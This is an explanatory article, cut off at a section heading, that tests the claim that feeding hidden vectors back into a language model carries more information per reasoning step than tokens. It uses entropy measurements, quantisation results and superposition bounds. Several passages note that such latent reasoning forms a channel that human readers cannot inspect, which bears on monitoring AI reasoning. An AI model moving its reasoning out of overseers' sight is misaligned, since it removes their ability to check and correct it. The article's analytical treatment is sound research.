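# Do latent vectors carry more information per reasoning step than tokens?

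## What is the argument that vectors carry more than words?

A language model is a neural network that continues text, and it tackles hard mathematical or programming problems by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. At every step the network computes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, uses it to pick one word or piece of a word, and starts the next step from that word. Proponents of the bandwidth argument say this discards most of what the network has just worked out. They argue that passing the vector itself to the next step would carry far more information, so the model would reason better or need fewer steps. This kind of reasoning is called neuralese. Much of the interest in it comes from AI safety, because people can read a model's written reasoning but cannot easily read its vectors.

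Whether the claim holds depends on what exactly passes from one step to the next in an ordinary model.

### One decoding step

A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, and it produces text one token at a time. It stores a vector for each token, called an embedding, which represents that token wherever it occurs. These vectors are 4,096 numbers long in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in GPT-3, according to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean*.

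Suppose the model has just written "therefore". To find the next token it makes one forward pass, that is, one run through all its layers. It looks up the embedding of "therefore" and sends it into the bottom layer. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector that came in, which *Write Back the Δ* (2026) expresses as

zₗ₊₁ = zₗ + Fₗ(zₗ),

where zₗ is the vector on arrival at layer l and Fₗ is whatever that layer computes. This running vector is the residual stream. It keeps the same length all the way up, and at any height it equals the original embedding plus everything that the layers below have added. Its value at one position after one layer is a hidden state.

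Each layer that processes "therefore" has an attention part, which fetches information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes the current position alone. For the attention part, the model keeps two vectors for every earlier position at every layer: a key, which determines how strongly a later position attends to this one, and a value, which the later position then receives. These stored vectors make up the attention cache, also called the KV cache. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard attention connects positions only at the same depth, so a low layer cannot look up what a high layer computed one token earlier.

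The model's top layer produces a hidden state, h. The model multiplies h by a matrix W to get a score for each entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) write this calculation as softmax(W·h) in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. The decoding program then samples a token from those probabilities. The token's embedding becomes the next input, and the model does not use h again.

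Suppose a model gives "add" a probability of 60% and "subtract" 40%, and the program draws "add". The next input is the embedding of "add", which would be the same if the probability had been 99%. This embedding carries no information about the original probabilities, though the attention cache may well retain some.

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes for itself on the way to an answer. This text helps because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence. When the model writes a token and reads it back, it runs through the layers again and can build on the earlier result. The token connects one run to the next, and the bandwidth argument starts from how many bits it can carry. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Singling out one item among N takes log₂ N bits, so 16 bits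 can single out one among 65,536. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) objects that the model reduces its entire top-layer vector to one token, which carries at most log₂ of the vocabulary size in bits.

### Three ways to send a vector back

The most radical remedy, which Hao and colleagues call Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), drops the token. A special marker switches the model into a latent mode and a second marker switches it back. Between the markers, the program samples no tokens and instead uses the top-layer hidden state from the previous position as the next input embedding. If the opening marker stands at position i, the model's inputs are ordinary embeddings up to i, then hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁ and so on until the closing marker, then embeddings again. Each vector fed back this way is a continuous thought. The hidden state can replace an embedding because it has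 the same number of dimensions, and the model's final normalisation layer keeps its values from growing too large.

An ordinary model hasn't been trained on hidden states as input, so it has to learn to use them. Hao and colleagues train theirs in stages, starting with worked examples that include a written chain of thought. At stage k, they replace each of the first k written steps with a fixed number of continuous thoughts and score the model only on the remaining text. This trains the vectors to help predict that text, not to encode the deleted steps. The procedure is slow because each thought is the input to the next, so n thoughts take n forward passes in sequence, plus one more for the remaining text.

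Coconut also has an advantage unrelated to how much information each step carries. Its continuous thoughts are differentiable, so training can use a later error to adjust an earlier thought directly, whereas sampling a token interrupts the gradient. If Coconut beats written reasoning on some task, carrying more information per step is therefore only one possible explanation.

Latent feedback is more conservative. It keeps the sampled token and sends the vector along with it. In the version of Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, the input at position t is

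uₜ = eₜ + W · rms(hₜ₋₁),

where eₜ is the embedding of the token just sampled, hₜ₋₁ is the top-layer hidden state that produced it, rms rescales that state to a standard size, and W is here a learned matrix that fits the state to the input. Wang and colleagues use a gate instead of a sum:

uₜ = (A · hₜ₋₁) ⊙ σ(B · eₜ).

A and B are learned matrices, σ maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token only determines how much of each entry gets through. Wang and colleagues chose this form because they suspected that a model would learn to ignore the hidden state if the two were simply added, although they found no sign of this in a small experiment. With either formula, the model still prints its chain of thought as ordinary text, while a second channel that the reader can't see runs alongside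 it.

Feedback makes such a model harder to train. Normally the whole training text is known in advance, so the model can process every position at once. With feedback, the input at position 50 requires the finished state from position 49, which requires the one from 48, so the positions would have to be processed in order. Both groups avoid this by making repeated passes over the text. The first pass runs as usual. On each later pass, every position receives the top-layer state that the position to its left reached on the previous pass. After k passes, a state has influenced inputs up to k − 1 positions ahead. Huang and colleagues note that two or three passes bring the states close to the point where another pass would not change them. Generation does not require repeated passes, because the model finishes processing each token before it begins the next.

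Xiong and colleagues let still more information pass from one token to the next. In their design, every part of each layer can also read the previous token's outputs from that layer and all the layers above it, and learned weights set how much each output contributes. They doubt that the top-layer state alone adds much, because training shapes it to predict the next token, which the next position receives anyway. Looped transformers, which run some layers several times within one forward pass, also keep intermediate results in vectors, but their loop stays at a single position.

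A third approach feeds back a blend of token embeddings. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, object to Coconut on the ground that in models above about 7 billion parameters the input embeddings and the output matrix are usually separate, so that a top-layer state does not belong to the space the bottom layer expects. They use the probabilities as a bridge:

next input = Σₖ p(k) · e(k),

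the sum, over all tokens k, of each token's probability times its embedding. In the earlier example the next input would be 0.6 times the embedding of "add" plus 0.4 times that of "subtract". In practice they drop the unlikely tokens before they mix. A 99% forecast comes back as almost the plain token, so the blend differs from ordinary decoding only where the model is in some doubt.

The method is attractive because it needs no training, but the model was never trained on such blends and can start repeating itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore track the entropy of the probabilities, which is the average number of bits needed to record the outcome. When the entropy stays below a threshold for several steps in a row, they end the thinking phase and have the model answer in normal text.

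### Where the argument comes from

The word "neuralese" is older than any of these designs and originally meant something else. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studied pairs of artificial agents that learn to cooperate by exchanging vectors. In one game, two cars must cross an intersection without seeing each other, and each sends the other a vector at every time step. The agents develop their code during training, so a person who intercepts a message can't tell whether it gives a position or announces a turn to go. "Neuralese" was a half-joking name for that code. The paper proposed translating a vector into an English phrase when both would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the sender's situation. It was not concerned with how much information vectors can carry or with a model's reasoning with itself. Each agent also carried a private memory vector from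 step to step, but "neuralese" referred only to the messages between agents.

In his report *QNRs* (2021), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes "quasilinguistic neural representations" as a medium for thought, in which vectors replace words and graphs (networks of labelled links) replace grammar. His two-page summary, *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021), argues that vectors are "strictly more expressive" than words because a vector can designate any word, and other things too. His post *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* gives the example of a face, which is easy to specify as a point in a space of roughly a hundred dimensions but very hard to specify in prose.

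This argument from containment is sound. If every word has a vector and some vectors have no word, vectors can express more than words. But the argument doesn't show how much more. Drexler also had a different use in mind, a written medium in which machines would store and share knowledge. He explicitly denied that plain sequences of vectors would make a good machine language, and he expected his structured alternative to be easier to interpret than the inside of a neural network. He suggested that such a store could be kept compact by drawing its vectors from a discrete list, each identified by an integer, which would bring back something much like a vocabulary of tokens.

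The 1,000-fold estimate appeared in April 2025 in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. In the entry for March 2027, OpenBrain's AI researchers give its next model "neuralese recurrence and memory". A box explaining the term compares today's models to a person with short-term memory loss who must keep writing thoughts down. It calculates that a token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 contains log₂(100,000) = 16.6 bits, around the size of one 16-bit floating-point number. The residual stream contains thousands of such numbers, so passing it back to the early layers would give the model a high-dimensional chain of thought, "potentially transmitting over 1,000 times more information".

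The box does not include a derivation of the thousand, but one can be reconstructed. If one token is worth about one number in the vector, the ratio is the length of the vector, which is several thousand. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, about 3,900 times the 16.6 bits of a token, so "over 1,000" is if anything modest. However, the 16.6 bits are the most a token can convey, while the 65,536 bits are the memory the vector occupies, regardless of how much information the model has stored there, so "potentially" is an important qualification in that sentence.

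Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge, as people who repeat the thousandfold figure often don't, that later forward passes can use the model's intermediate activations for earlier tokens through the attention cache. But they argue that only a token can take information from the later layers back to the earlier ones, so a chain of reasoning with more consecutive operations than the model has layers must go through tokens at some stage. Wang and colleagues make the same concession in their 2026 restatement, where unspoken results persist in the cache but stay at the layer where they arose. This ties the claim about bandwidth to a claim about depth of computation, and the two are easy to confuse.

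Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote that, to their knowledge, no leading company had yet built neuralese into its frontier models. They guessed that the gain was small compared with the loss of parallel training, and forecast that the tradeoff would improve by April 2027. The latent feedback papers use multi-pass training to try to avoid that loss.

### The five premises

Laid out in full, the argument needs more than its arithmetic:

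1. A token carries only a few bits from one step to the next.
2. A vector of several thousand numbers can hold many more.
3. The model can write that information into the vector, and can read it out again in the next pass.
4. Later steps have no other way to get it, whether from the attention cache or by computing it afresh.
5. Having it makes the model reason better.

The calculation in *AI 2027* concerns the sizes of a token and a vector, and Drexler's containment argument concerns only the vector. Neither shows that a trained network can fill thousands of numbers with distinct, recoverable content. Because of the cache, some of what a vector holds will be available to later steps anyway, so the fourth premise is a matter of degree. A model could also satisfy the first four premises and still gain nothing, if the extra information didn't help with the problem. Each premise therefore needs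 its own test, and the tests follow in the order of the list.

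## How much information does one token carry?

A single token can carry at most log₂|V| bits, where |V| is the vocabulary size. That is 16.6 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 entries, 17.0 bits for Llama 3's 128,256 and 17.6 bits for 200,000.

Doubling the vocabulary adds only one bit per token, since log₂(2|V|) = log₂|V| + 1. A model would have to square its vocabulary to double the number of bits. Going from 16.6 to 33.2 bits would take 10 billion entries, each with its own embedding, so designers can't increase a token's capacity much this way.

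*AI 2027* gives a figure of 16.6 bits per token, which posts such as *an idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* repeat. This is a maximum that a token reaches only when every entry in the vocabulary is equally likely, and a model that chose tokens that way would write gibberish.

### Why most tokens fall far below the ceiling

How much a token tells a reader depends on how well the reader could have predicted it. If a token had probability p, its appearance conveys −log₂ p bits. The average over all the tokens that might have appeared is the entropy,

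H = −Σₖ p(k) · log₂ p(k),

where p(k) is the probability of token k given the text so far.

Suppose a model has just written "on the other" and gives "hand" a probability of 99% and "side" the remaining 1%. "Hand" would convey 0.014 bits and "side" 6.6 bits. The entropy is the average weighted by probability, 0.99 × 0.014 + 0.01 × 6.6, or about 0.08 bits. If four words are instead equally likely to begin the next sentence, the entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, about 25 times as much. The earlier choice between "add" at 60% and "subtract" at 40% has an entropy of 0.97 bits, though the ceiling is the same in all three cases.

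Much of written language resembles the first case. Once a writer has begun a word, a stock phrase or an equation, spelling, grammar and arithmetic determine most of what follows. A model learns these regularities during training, and the better it predicts text, the fewer bits each token carries for it.

Tuning a raw text predictor into an assistant narrows the choice of next token further. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures this in Llama models by converting entropy, H, into a branching factor, 2 to the power H, which is the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty. Tuning cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, or 1 to 2.3 bits per token. At the start of an answer, the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2, or from 3.6 bits to 0.3. It also tended to shrink as the text grew longer, which suggests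 that tokens late in a long chain of thought carry even less information than early ones.

### Measured entropies of reasoning text

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy at each of more than a million tokens that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B produced while working on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. If these figures are in nats, the usual unit in machine-learning code (1 nat is 1.44 bits), the upper threshold is 0.97 bits, roughly the entropy of a choice between two equally likely tokens. The tokens with the lowest entropy were mostly word endings, fragments of code and pieces of mathematical expressions. Those with the highest were words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", where the reasoning can change direction.

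Entropy is similarly unevenly distributed across tokens in larger samples. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) ranked 45.9 million tokens from three reasoning models by entropy. The lowest 60% contributed almost nothing to the total entropy.

*Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for an average in bits. It computes the entropy of the model QwQ-32B at each token in 2,000 of the model's reasoning texts, about 23 million tokens in total. The paper's separate averages for different kinds of token combine to about 1.2 bits per token. This is about 7% of the 17.2-bit maximum for QwQ-32B's vocabulary of 151,669 entries. The average rises to 1.9 bits when computed with a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the same texts.

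Entropy therefore depends on the reader as well as the text, and this is clearer in smaller models. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) reports entropies recorded while models wrote their own solutions to school mathematics problems and while they read reference solutions. The table converts these figures from nats.

| Model making the predictions | Text | Average bits per token | Source |
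|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | its own reasoning | 1.2 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | QwQ-32B's reasoning | 1.9 | Zhao and colleagues |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | its own reasoning | 0.8 | Papamichalis and Ruane |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | its own reasoning | 0.1 | Papamichalis and Ruane |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | reference solutions | 0.7 | Papamichalis and Ruane |
| GPT-2 | reference solutions | 4.2 | Papamichalis and Ruane |

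The reference solutions carry about six times as many bits per token under GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, as under Qwen2.5-1.5B. This ratio is rough because the two models split text into tokens differently. Even GPT-2's figure is well below its maximum of about 15.6 bits per token.

### Do the high-entropy tokens matter most?

High-entropy tokens seem to matter more for training. Wang, Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and an automatic check of its answers determines how its weights change. They let only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy influence those changes. An 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as it did when trained on all tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 7.7 points higher on AIME 2024 and 11.0 points higher on AIME 2025. Training on only the other 80% made performance much worse.

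They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, separately for high-entropy tokens and the rest. Lowering it for the high-entropy tokens hurt accuracy considerably more than lowering it for the others. Raising it for the others could make the model write nonsense.

These results show where in a chain of thought the model makes its decisions. When the model predicts a token with near certainty, there is almost no alternative for training to encourage. Later steps may still depend on these predictable tokens. For example, the value of x in an equation may be easy for the model to predict and still be essential to the next line.

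High entropy isn't a reliable sign of important content either. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) examined the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy in each reasoning text and found mainly markers of hesitation or redirection, with little vocabulary from the subject itself. Papamichalis and Ruane point out that a model's uncertainty at one position combines uncertainty about whether to write a connecting word, which one to write, and what substantive content to write instead. In one reasoning model, the first two accounted for 41% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy. But in the same model, the choice of connecting word carried 1.16 bits of information about the first substantive token after it.

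Papamichalis and Ruane tested whether a token's unpredictability indicates how much an answer depends on it. They had models write out their reasoning, deleted part of it, and asked them to answer from what remained. Once they also removed every restatement of the answer, none of their methods for scoring individual tokens worked better than keeping a random unbroken block of text. A token's entropy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness, at least in these models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

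### Computation and chance in one token

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, is careful to separate the calculation of the probabilities from the draw that follows. Most current software for running language models does the drawing with a method that *DiFR* (2025) sets out:

token = the k with the largest ℓₖ + T · gₖ.

Here ℓₖ is the model's score for vocabulary entry k, T is the temperature, and gₖ is a fresh random number for each entry, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. At T = 1, the chance of picking each token equals its softmax probability. *Gumbel Straight Flow* (2026) notes that the random numbers and the earlier text together determine the token.

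The scores come from the model's computation, but the random numbers carry no information about the problem. A sampled "add" shows later steps that the model found "add" plausible and that the draw happened to favour it. Later steps depend on which branch the text has taken, and the randomness may help a model explore. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* describes two losses of information, one when the model reduces its vector to a set of probabilities and another when the program reduces those to a single token.

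At temperature zero the random term vanishes, and the program takes the token with the highest score. The question then determines the whole chain of thought, except that small rounding differences between runs can change the choice when two scores are nearly equal. Ignoring those differences, anyone with the model and enough time could work out the chain in advance, so its Shannon entropy is zero.

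This is a problem for a bound that *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong et al., 2026) uses to compare text with vectors. Given the question, the information about a model's reasoning recoverable from N written tokens is at most the entropy of those tokens, which is at most N · log₂|V|. The bound is correct, but at temperature zero the tokens' entropy given the question is zero, even though models that decode this way still solve more problems when they write out their steps.

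The puzzle arises because Shannon's measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that a deterministic calculation can create information for a reader with limited computation. Suppose a model has written "23 × 37 =" and its vocabulary has a single token for every three-digit number. A reader who can multiply learns nothing from the next token, "851", but one who can't, and who considers all 900 three-digit numbers equally likely, learns log₂ 900 ≈ 9.8 bits. The model's next forward pass is between these two readers. It runs the same network, so it could redo the multiplication, but that would use up layers it needs for the next operation.

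The measured 1.2 bits therefore cannot simply replace 16.6 in the bandwidth argument. The model and the earlier text already determine the next token's probabilities, so the entropies in the table measure only the uncertainty in sampling it. They leave out the results of computation that a token passes to a step that has not yet done that computation. A token may give such a step much more than one bit of information.

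A token can carry at most log₂|V| bits on average, where |V| is the vocabulary size. At temperature zero, each possible top-layer vector leads to one token, so the vectors fall into at most |V| groups, and a reader who sees the token learns only which group the vector was in. With a vocabulary of 100,000 entries, a single token can distinguish at most 100,000 outcomes of the preceding computation, however uncertain the reader was about the outcome.

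### Longer text has no fixed limit

The ceiling applies to one token at a time. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), which compares text with vectors, gives the capacity of n tokens as n · log₂|V| bits, because they can form |V|ⁿ different sequences. Two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10 billion sequences, and a hundred tokens can form 10⁵⁰⁰. Most of these are nonsense that a model would never write. At 1.2 bits per token, a hundred tokens carry as much information as a choice among about 10³⁶ equally likely texts. A model can record more by writing more tokens, until it runs out of context, the amount of text it can process at once.

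Using more tokens takes more time and computation, because each token requires a forward pass and the passes must run one after another. A vector of 4,096 numbers occupies 65,536 bits. Writing out those bits would take about 3,900 tokens if each token carried the maximum possible information, but more than 50,000 at the density of QwQ-32B's reasoning. These figures don't account for how much of the vector a model can read back. For comparison, QwQ-32B writes about 14,000 tokens on average for an AIME 2024 problem.

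Models can be trained to say somewhat more with each token. Zhao and colleagues added 250 entries to the vocabularies of three reasoning models, many of them frequent phrases such as "Let's check", and trained the models to use them. In QwQ-32B, this raised the maximum information per token by only about 0.002 bits. Yet reasoning became 8.1% shorter on average across the three models and five mathematics benchmarks, because one token could now replace several predictable ones. Most changes in accuracy were too small to distinguish from noise, though one model lost 3.3 points on one benchmark.

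The gain was limited by how well a model could adapt to the new entries. Zhao and colleagues gave QwQ-32B a larger, unfiltered set of merged tokens, which should have shortened existing texts by 17.7%. Early in training, the model instead wrote 25% more, and its average accuracy fell from 63% to 40%. The same passage could now be written with either the merged token or its original pieces, and the model split its probability between the two.

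## How much could one vector hold in principle?

A vector of 4,096 numbers has storage for 65,536 bits, about 3,900 times the maximum for a token. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) use the same measure in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* to calculate that a vector of 2,048 numbers in a small Llama model has room for 1,931 tokens. In practice, they recovered far less text.

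Capacity, the number of bits a channel can carry reliably, also depends on what the receiver can tell apart. Suppose one number in a vector could be either 0.730 or 0.734, which the common 16-bit format bfloat16 stores as neighbouring values. The next layer multiplies that number by a weight and adds the result to 4,095 other such products. If the sum is effectively the same in both cases, nothing later in the model can depend on the difference. Bfloat16 also uses 8 of its 16 bits for an exponent that covers values from roughly 10⁻³⁸ to 10³⁸, and a vector whose numbers are mostly of similar size uses very little of that range.

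A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, gives a bound that makes the precision explicit. If each number lies between −R and R, and two values must differ by at least δ for a reader to distinguish them, a vector of d numbers can carry at most

d · log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits.

With R = 1 and δ = 2/15, each number has 16 distinguishable values, or 4 bits, so a vector of 4,096 numbers carries at most 16,384 bits. If a reader can only tell which end of the range each number is at, the maximum is 4,096 bits. With unlimited precision there is no maximum, so calculating a vector's capacity requires an assumption about precision as well as its length.

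Chen and colleagues take the same approach when they compare written and latent reasoning. They replace the 16 bits with an unspecified number of reliable bits per dimension, and they caution that a hidden state may encode noise and spurious correlations as well as useful computation. A vector with 4,096 dimensions needs only 0.004 reliable bits per dimension to match the 16.6 bits of a token.

### How coarse can the numbers be?

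Engineers often round a model's numbers to fewer bits to save memory and computation, which is called quantisation. The experiments relevant to what a vector carries are those that round the activations, the numbers that a model computes afresh at each token, including the vectors that enter each layer. Rounding the weights reveals little about what a vector carries, because the weights are the same for every text.

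*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, isolates the effect of activation precision by comparing three versions of a 375-billion-parameter model that have the same 4-bit weights and differ only in the precision of their activations. The average score on three benchmarks fell by 0.74 points with 4-bit activations, fell by 0.07 with 8-bit activations, and rose by 0.75 with 16-bit activations. Rounding the weights should not improve a model, so the 0.75-point rise suggests that chance can move the average by about as much as it fell with 4-bit activations.

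*ARCQuant* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-32B, which performed almost as well with 4-bit weights and activations as with 16-bit ones. The method uses somewhat more than 4 bits per original number because it adds extra channels to compensate for rounding errors. Four-bit formats also have overhead. In Nvidia's NVFP4 format, each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, and *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) describes a further 32-bit factor. This comes to about 4.5 bits per number, or about 18,400 bits for a vector of 4,096 numbers.

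The 16-bit count therefore overstates what these models need from their activations by a factor of about 3.6. The reduced capacity is still about 1,100 times the maximum of a token. The true figure could be much lower, because a model that loses almost nothing at 4 bits may be using far fewer than 4. It could also be higher, because these methods round a vector as it enters a layer's matrix multiplications, while the residual stream can stay at higher precision. Small contributions from many layers can then add up before a later layer reads them. These models also reason in ordinary text, and a model trained to feed its vectors back might learn to make finer distinctions.

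### Capacity in the presence of noise

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, derived a formula that covers disturbances more generally. For d numbers with noise added to each, the capacity is

C = (d/2) · log₂(1 + SNR).

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the average square of the signal divided by the average square of the noise. The formula requires noise that follows a bell curve, has the same strength in every dimension and is independent across dimensions. It also requires a limit on the average size of the signal, which a language model's normalisation layers roughly provide. The result is the best that any code could achieve, with no limit on the computation used for decoding.

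| SNR | Typical size of the noise | Bits per number | Bits in 4,096 numbers | Multiple of a 16.6-bit token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | a tenth of the signal | 3.3 | 13,600 | 820 |
| 1 | equal to the signal | 0.5 | 2,048 | 123 |
| 0.01 | ten times the signal | 0.007 | 29 | 1.8 |

The bandwidth advantage of the same vector can thus range from several hundredfold to less than twofold, and it disappears at an SNR of about 0.006. When the SNR is already high, more precision brings only modest gains. Cutting the noise in the first row to a tenth of its size would raise the SNR to 10,000 but only double the capacity.

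A forward pass has no random noise apart from small rounding errors. In this calculation, noise means anything that prevents a later layer from extracting a particular piece of information. That includes rounding errors and any other content of the vector that the layer can't separate from that information. The same vector can therefore have a high SNR for one piece of information and a low SNR for another.

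*Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) finds that rounding the inputs of a 27-billion-parameter model's layers to 4 bits introduces a relative error of 7.5% to 9.2%. If this is the length of the error divided by the length of the vector, the SNR is between about 120 and 180. With rounding as the only source of noise, the formula gives roughly 14,100 to 15,300 bits for 4,096 numbers, a little below the 16,384 bits that 4-bit numbers occupy.

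The same measurements show that real vectors spread their signal less evenly than an ideal code for this channel would. The largest values entering a layer were typically between 48 and 370 times the root-mean-square size. The first row of the table is therefore a reasonable guide to how much information could survive 4-bit rounding, but not to how much a model puts in the vector or how much of that the next step can use.

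### More features than dimensions

A network is unlikely to use Shannon's ideal code. Many researchers who study the internals of trained networks use a simpler picture, in which a vector is a sum of features. A feature is a property of the text or of the computation so far, such as "this passage is in French" or "x is negative". Each feature has its own direction, and when the feature is active, the model adds that direction to the vector, scaled by the feature's strength.

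A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. Superposition means storing more features than that by letting their directions overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks can learn to do this, though they thought it very unclear which of their findings would carry over to real networks.

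The simplest case has two features and a single number. The network adds 1 if the first feature is active and subtracts 1 if the second is. A positive value indicates the first feature, a negative value the second, and zero neither. The code fails only when both are active, because the 1 and the -1 cancel out. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the other, this happens once in 10,000 cases. Superposition works better when features are sparser, meaning that fewer are active at once.

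The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 result in geometry, implies that the number of nearly perpendicular directions a space can hold grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, for any fixed tolerance in the angle. By a standard estimate, a million random directions can fit into 4,096 dimensions with every pair within about seven degrees of a right angle.

A large model may have a million features or more. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites research that identified about twelve million interpretable features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Such totals are uncertain because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the usual tool for finding features scores almost as well on several tests when its directions barely move from their random starting points.

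If 100 of a million features are active, the number of possible combinations is the binomial coefficient "1,000,000 choose 100". Its logarithm gives the information in bits:

log₂(1,000,000 choose 100) ≈ 1,470.

The 1,470 bits are about 89 times a token's maximum of 16.6 bits and 2% of the raw storage count. If a reader can also distinguish four levels of strength for each active feature, that adds 200 bits. Both figures are maximums that assume every possibility is equally likely. Real vectors hold less because features tend to occur together. A passage about chess, for example, probably also mentions a game and an opponent.

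### Reading the features back

A sum of many vectors can be hard to separate even when every pair of directions is nearly perpendicular. A layer can check for one feature by measuring how far the vector extends in that feature's direction, but the other active features also contribute a little to the measurement. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical size of this interference as √(k/d) for k active features of strength 1 with random directions in d dimensions. For 100 features in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.16.

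An active feature then reads as roughly 1 ± 0.16 and an inactive one as 0 ± 0.16. If the threshold is set halfway between, at 0.5, interference pushes about 7 in 10,000 inactive features above it. With nearly a million inactive features, that produces almost 700 false positives, compared with only 100 active features. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduces the false positives to about one but misses five or six of the active features.

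Li and colleagues derive how many dimensions it takes for such threshold readings to get every feature right:

d ≈ k · (√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))²,

where m is the total number of features. For 100 active features out of a million, this comes to about 6,900. A more elaborate method called the Lasso, which searches for a small set of features that together account for the vector, needs about 2k · ln(m − k), or 2,800. These formulas are exact only in the limit of very many features. They suggest all the same that a vector of 4,096 numbers could hold the full 1,470 bits for a reader that carries out a search, while a reader that checks each feature separately would make some mistakes.

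The next layer of a language model is closer to the simple reader, because it multiplies the vector by a matrix and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. But several layers in a row might perform something like a search.

Li and colleagues' figures also assume that the active features are a random set. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) requires accurate readings for every possible set of k active features, including the sets whose directions interfere most. With linear readings, the number of dimensions must grow nearly as k², so twice as many active features need about four times the dimensions. With unrestricted decoding, it grows only in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. Garg and colleagues show that applying a threshold or another simple nonlinear function to each linear reading does not help much.

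Superposition therefore lets a vector represent a very large number of possible features, but only a limited number at once. This would limit how many lines of reasoning a vector could hold at the same time, since each line would add active features and increase interference with the others.

### Storing features and computing with them

A reasoning step has to compute new features from old ones, such as "x is negative and y is even" from "x is negative" and "y is even". Adler and Shavit prove that computing features takes far more neurons than storing them. A network with n neurons per layer can represent exponentially many features, but for the problems they study it can compute at most on the order of n²/log n.

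The proof works by counting how many different tasks the network's weights can specify. Suppose a network must output any million chosen combinations of features in any order. A million outputs can be put in 1,000,000! orders, so the weights must hold about 18.5 million bits to specify one of them. A square matrix for 4,096 neurons has 16.8 million weights. With a few bits per weight and a fixed number of layers, a network of this width can therefore handle roughly a million features, but not exponentially many.

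The limit applies to an architecture that must be able to carry out any task in a large family. Shi and colleagues note that a single, specialised function can require much less. The limit also concerns how many features a network can compute across all inputs, which only weakly affects the information in one vector. If a model had 10¹² features instead of a million, 100 active ones would carry about 3,460 bits instead of 1,470.

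The number of active features matters more here too. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes logical ANDs of pairs of features with close to the minimum number of neurons, but it works only for inputs with at most two active features. Extending it to v active features multiplies its size by a factor that grows as v · 2ᵛ, which makes it impractical for 100. Li and colleagues' formulas give a smaller increase for a single layer that reads out the AND of every possible pair. With 100 active features out of a million, such a layer needs about 20,600 dimensions, three times as many as reading out the features themselves.

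In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study what a network can be built to do. In their construction, each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are active. A later layer tests whether two particular features are both active by averaging over all the neurons connected to both. Other active features also make some of those neurons fire, but averaging keeps the error small when few features are active.

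Errors still build up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that restore each feature to a clean 0 or 1. They argue that a network of width d with these extra layers can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5. For d = 4,096, that would be about 262,000, or 64 times the network's width. The result is that such a network exists, but training might not find it. The estimate also leaves out logarithmic factors, which can be huge at realistic sizes. In a related result by the same group, Shi and colleagues calculate that one such factor is about 25 billion for a million features.

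The need for error correction probably matters more to the bandwidth argument than the exact exponents do. A model that computes with features in superposition must either use some of its layers to clean up interference or keep few enough features active that the interference does little harm.

### Do real vectors use all their dimensions?

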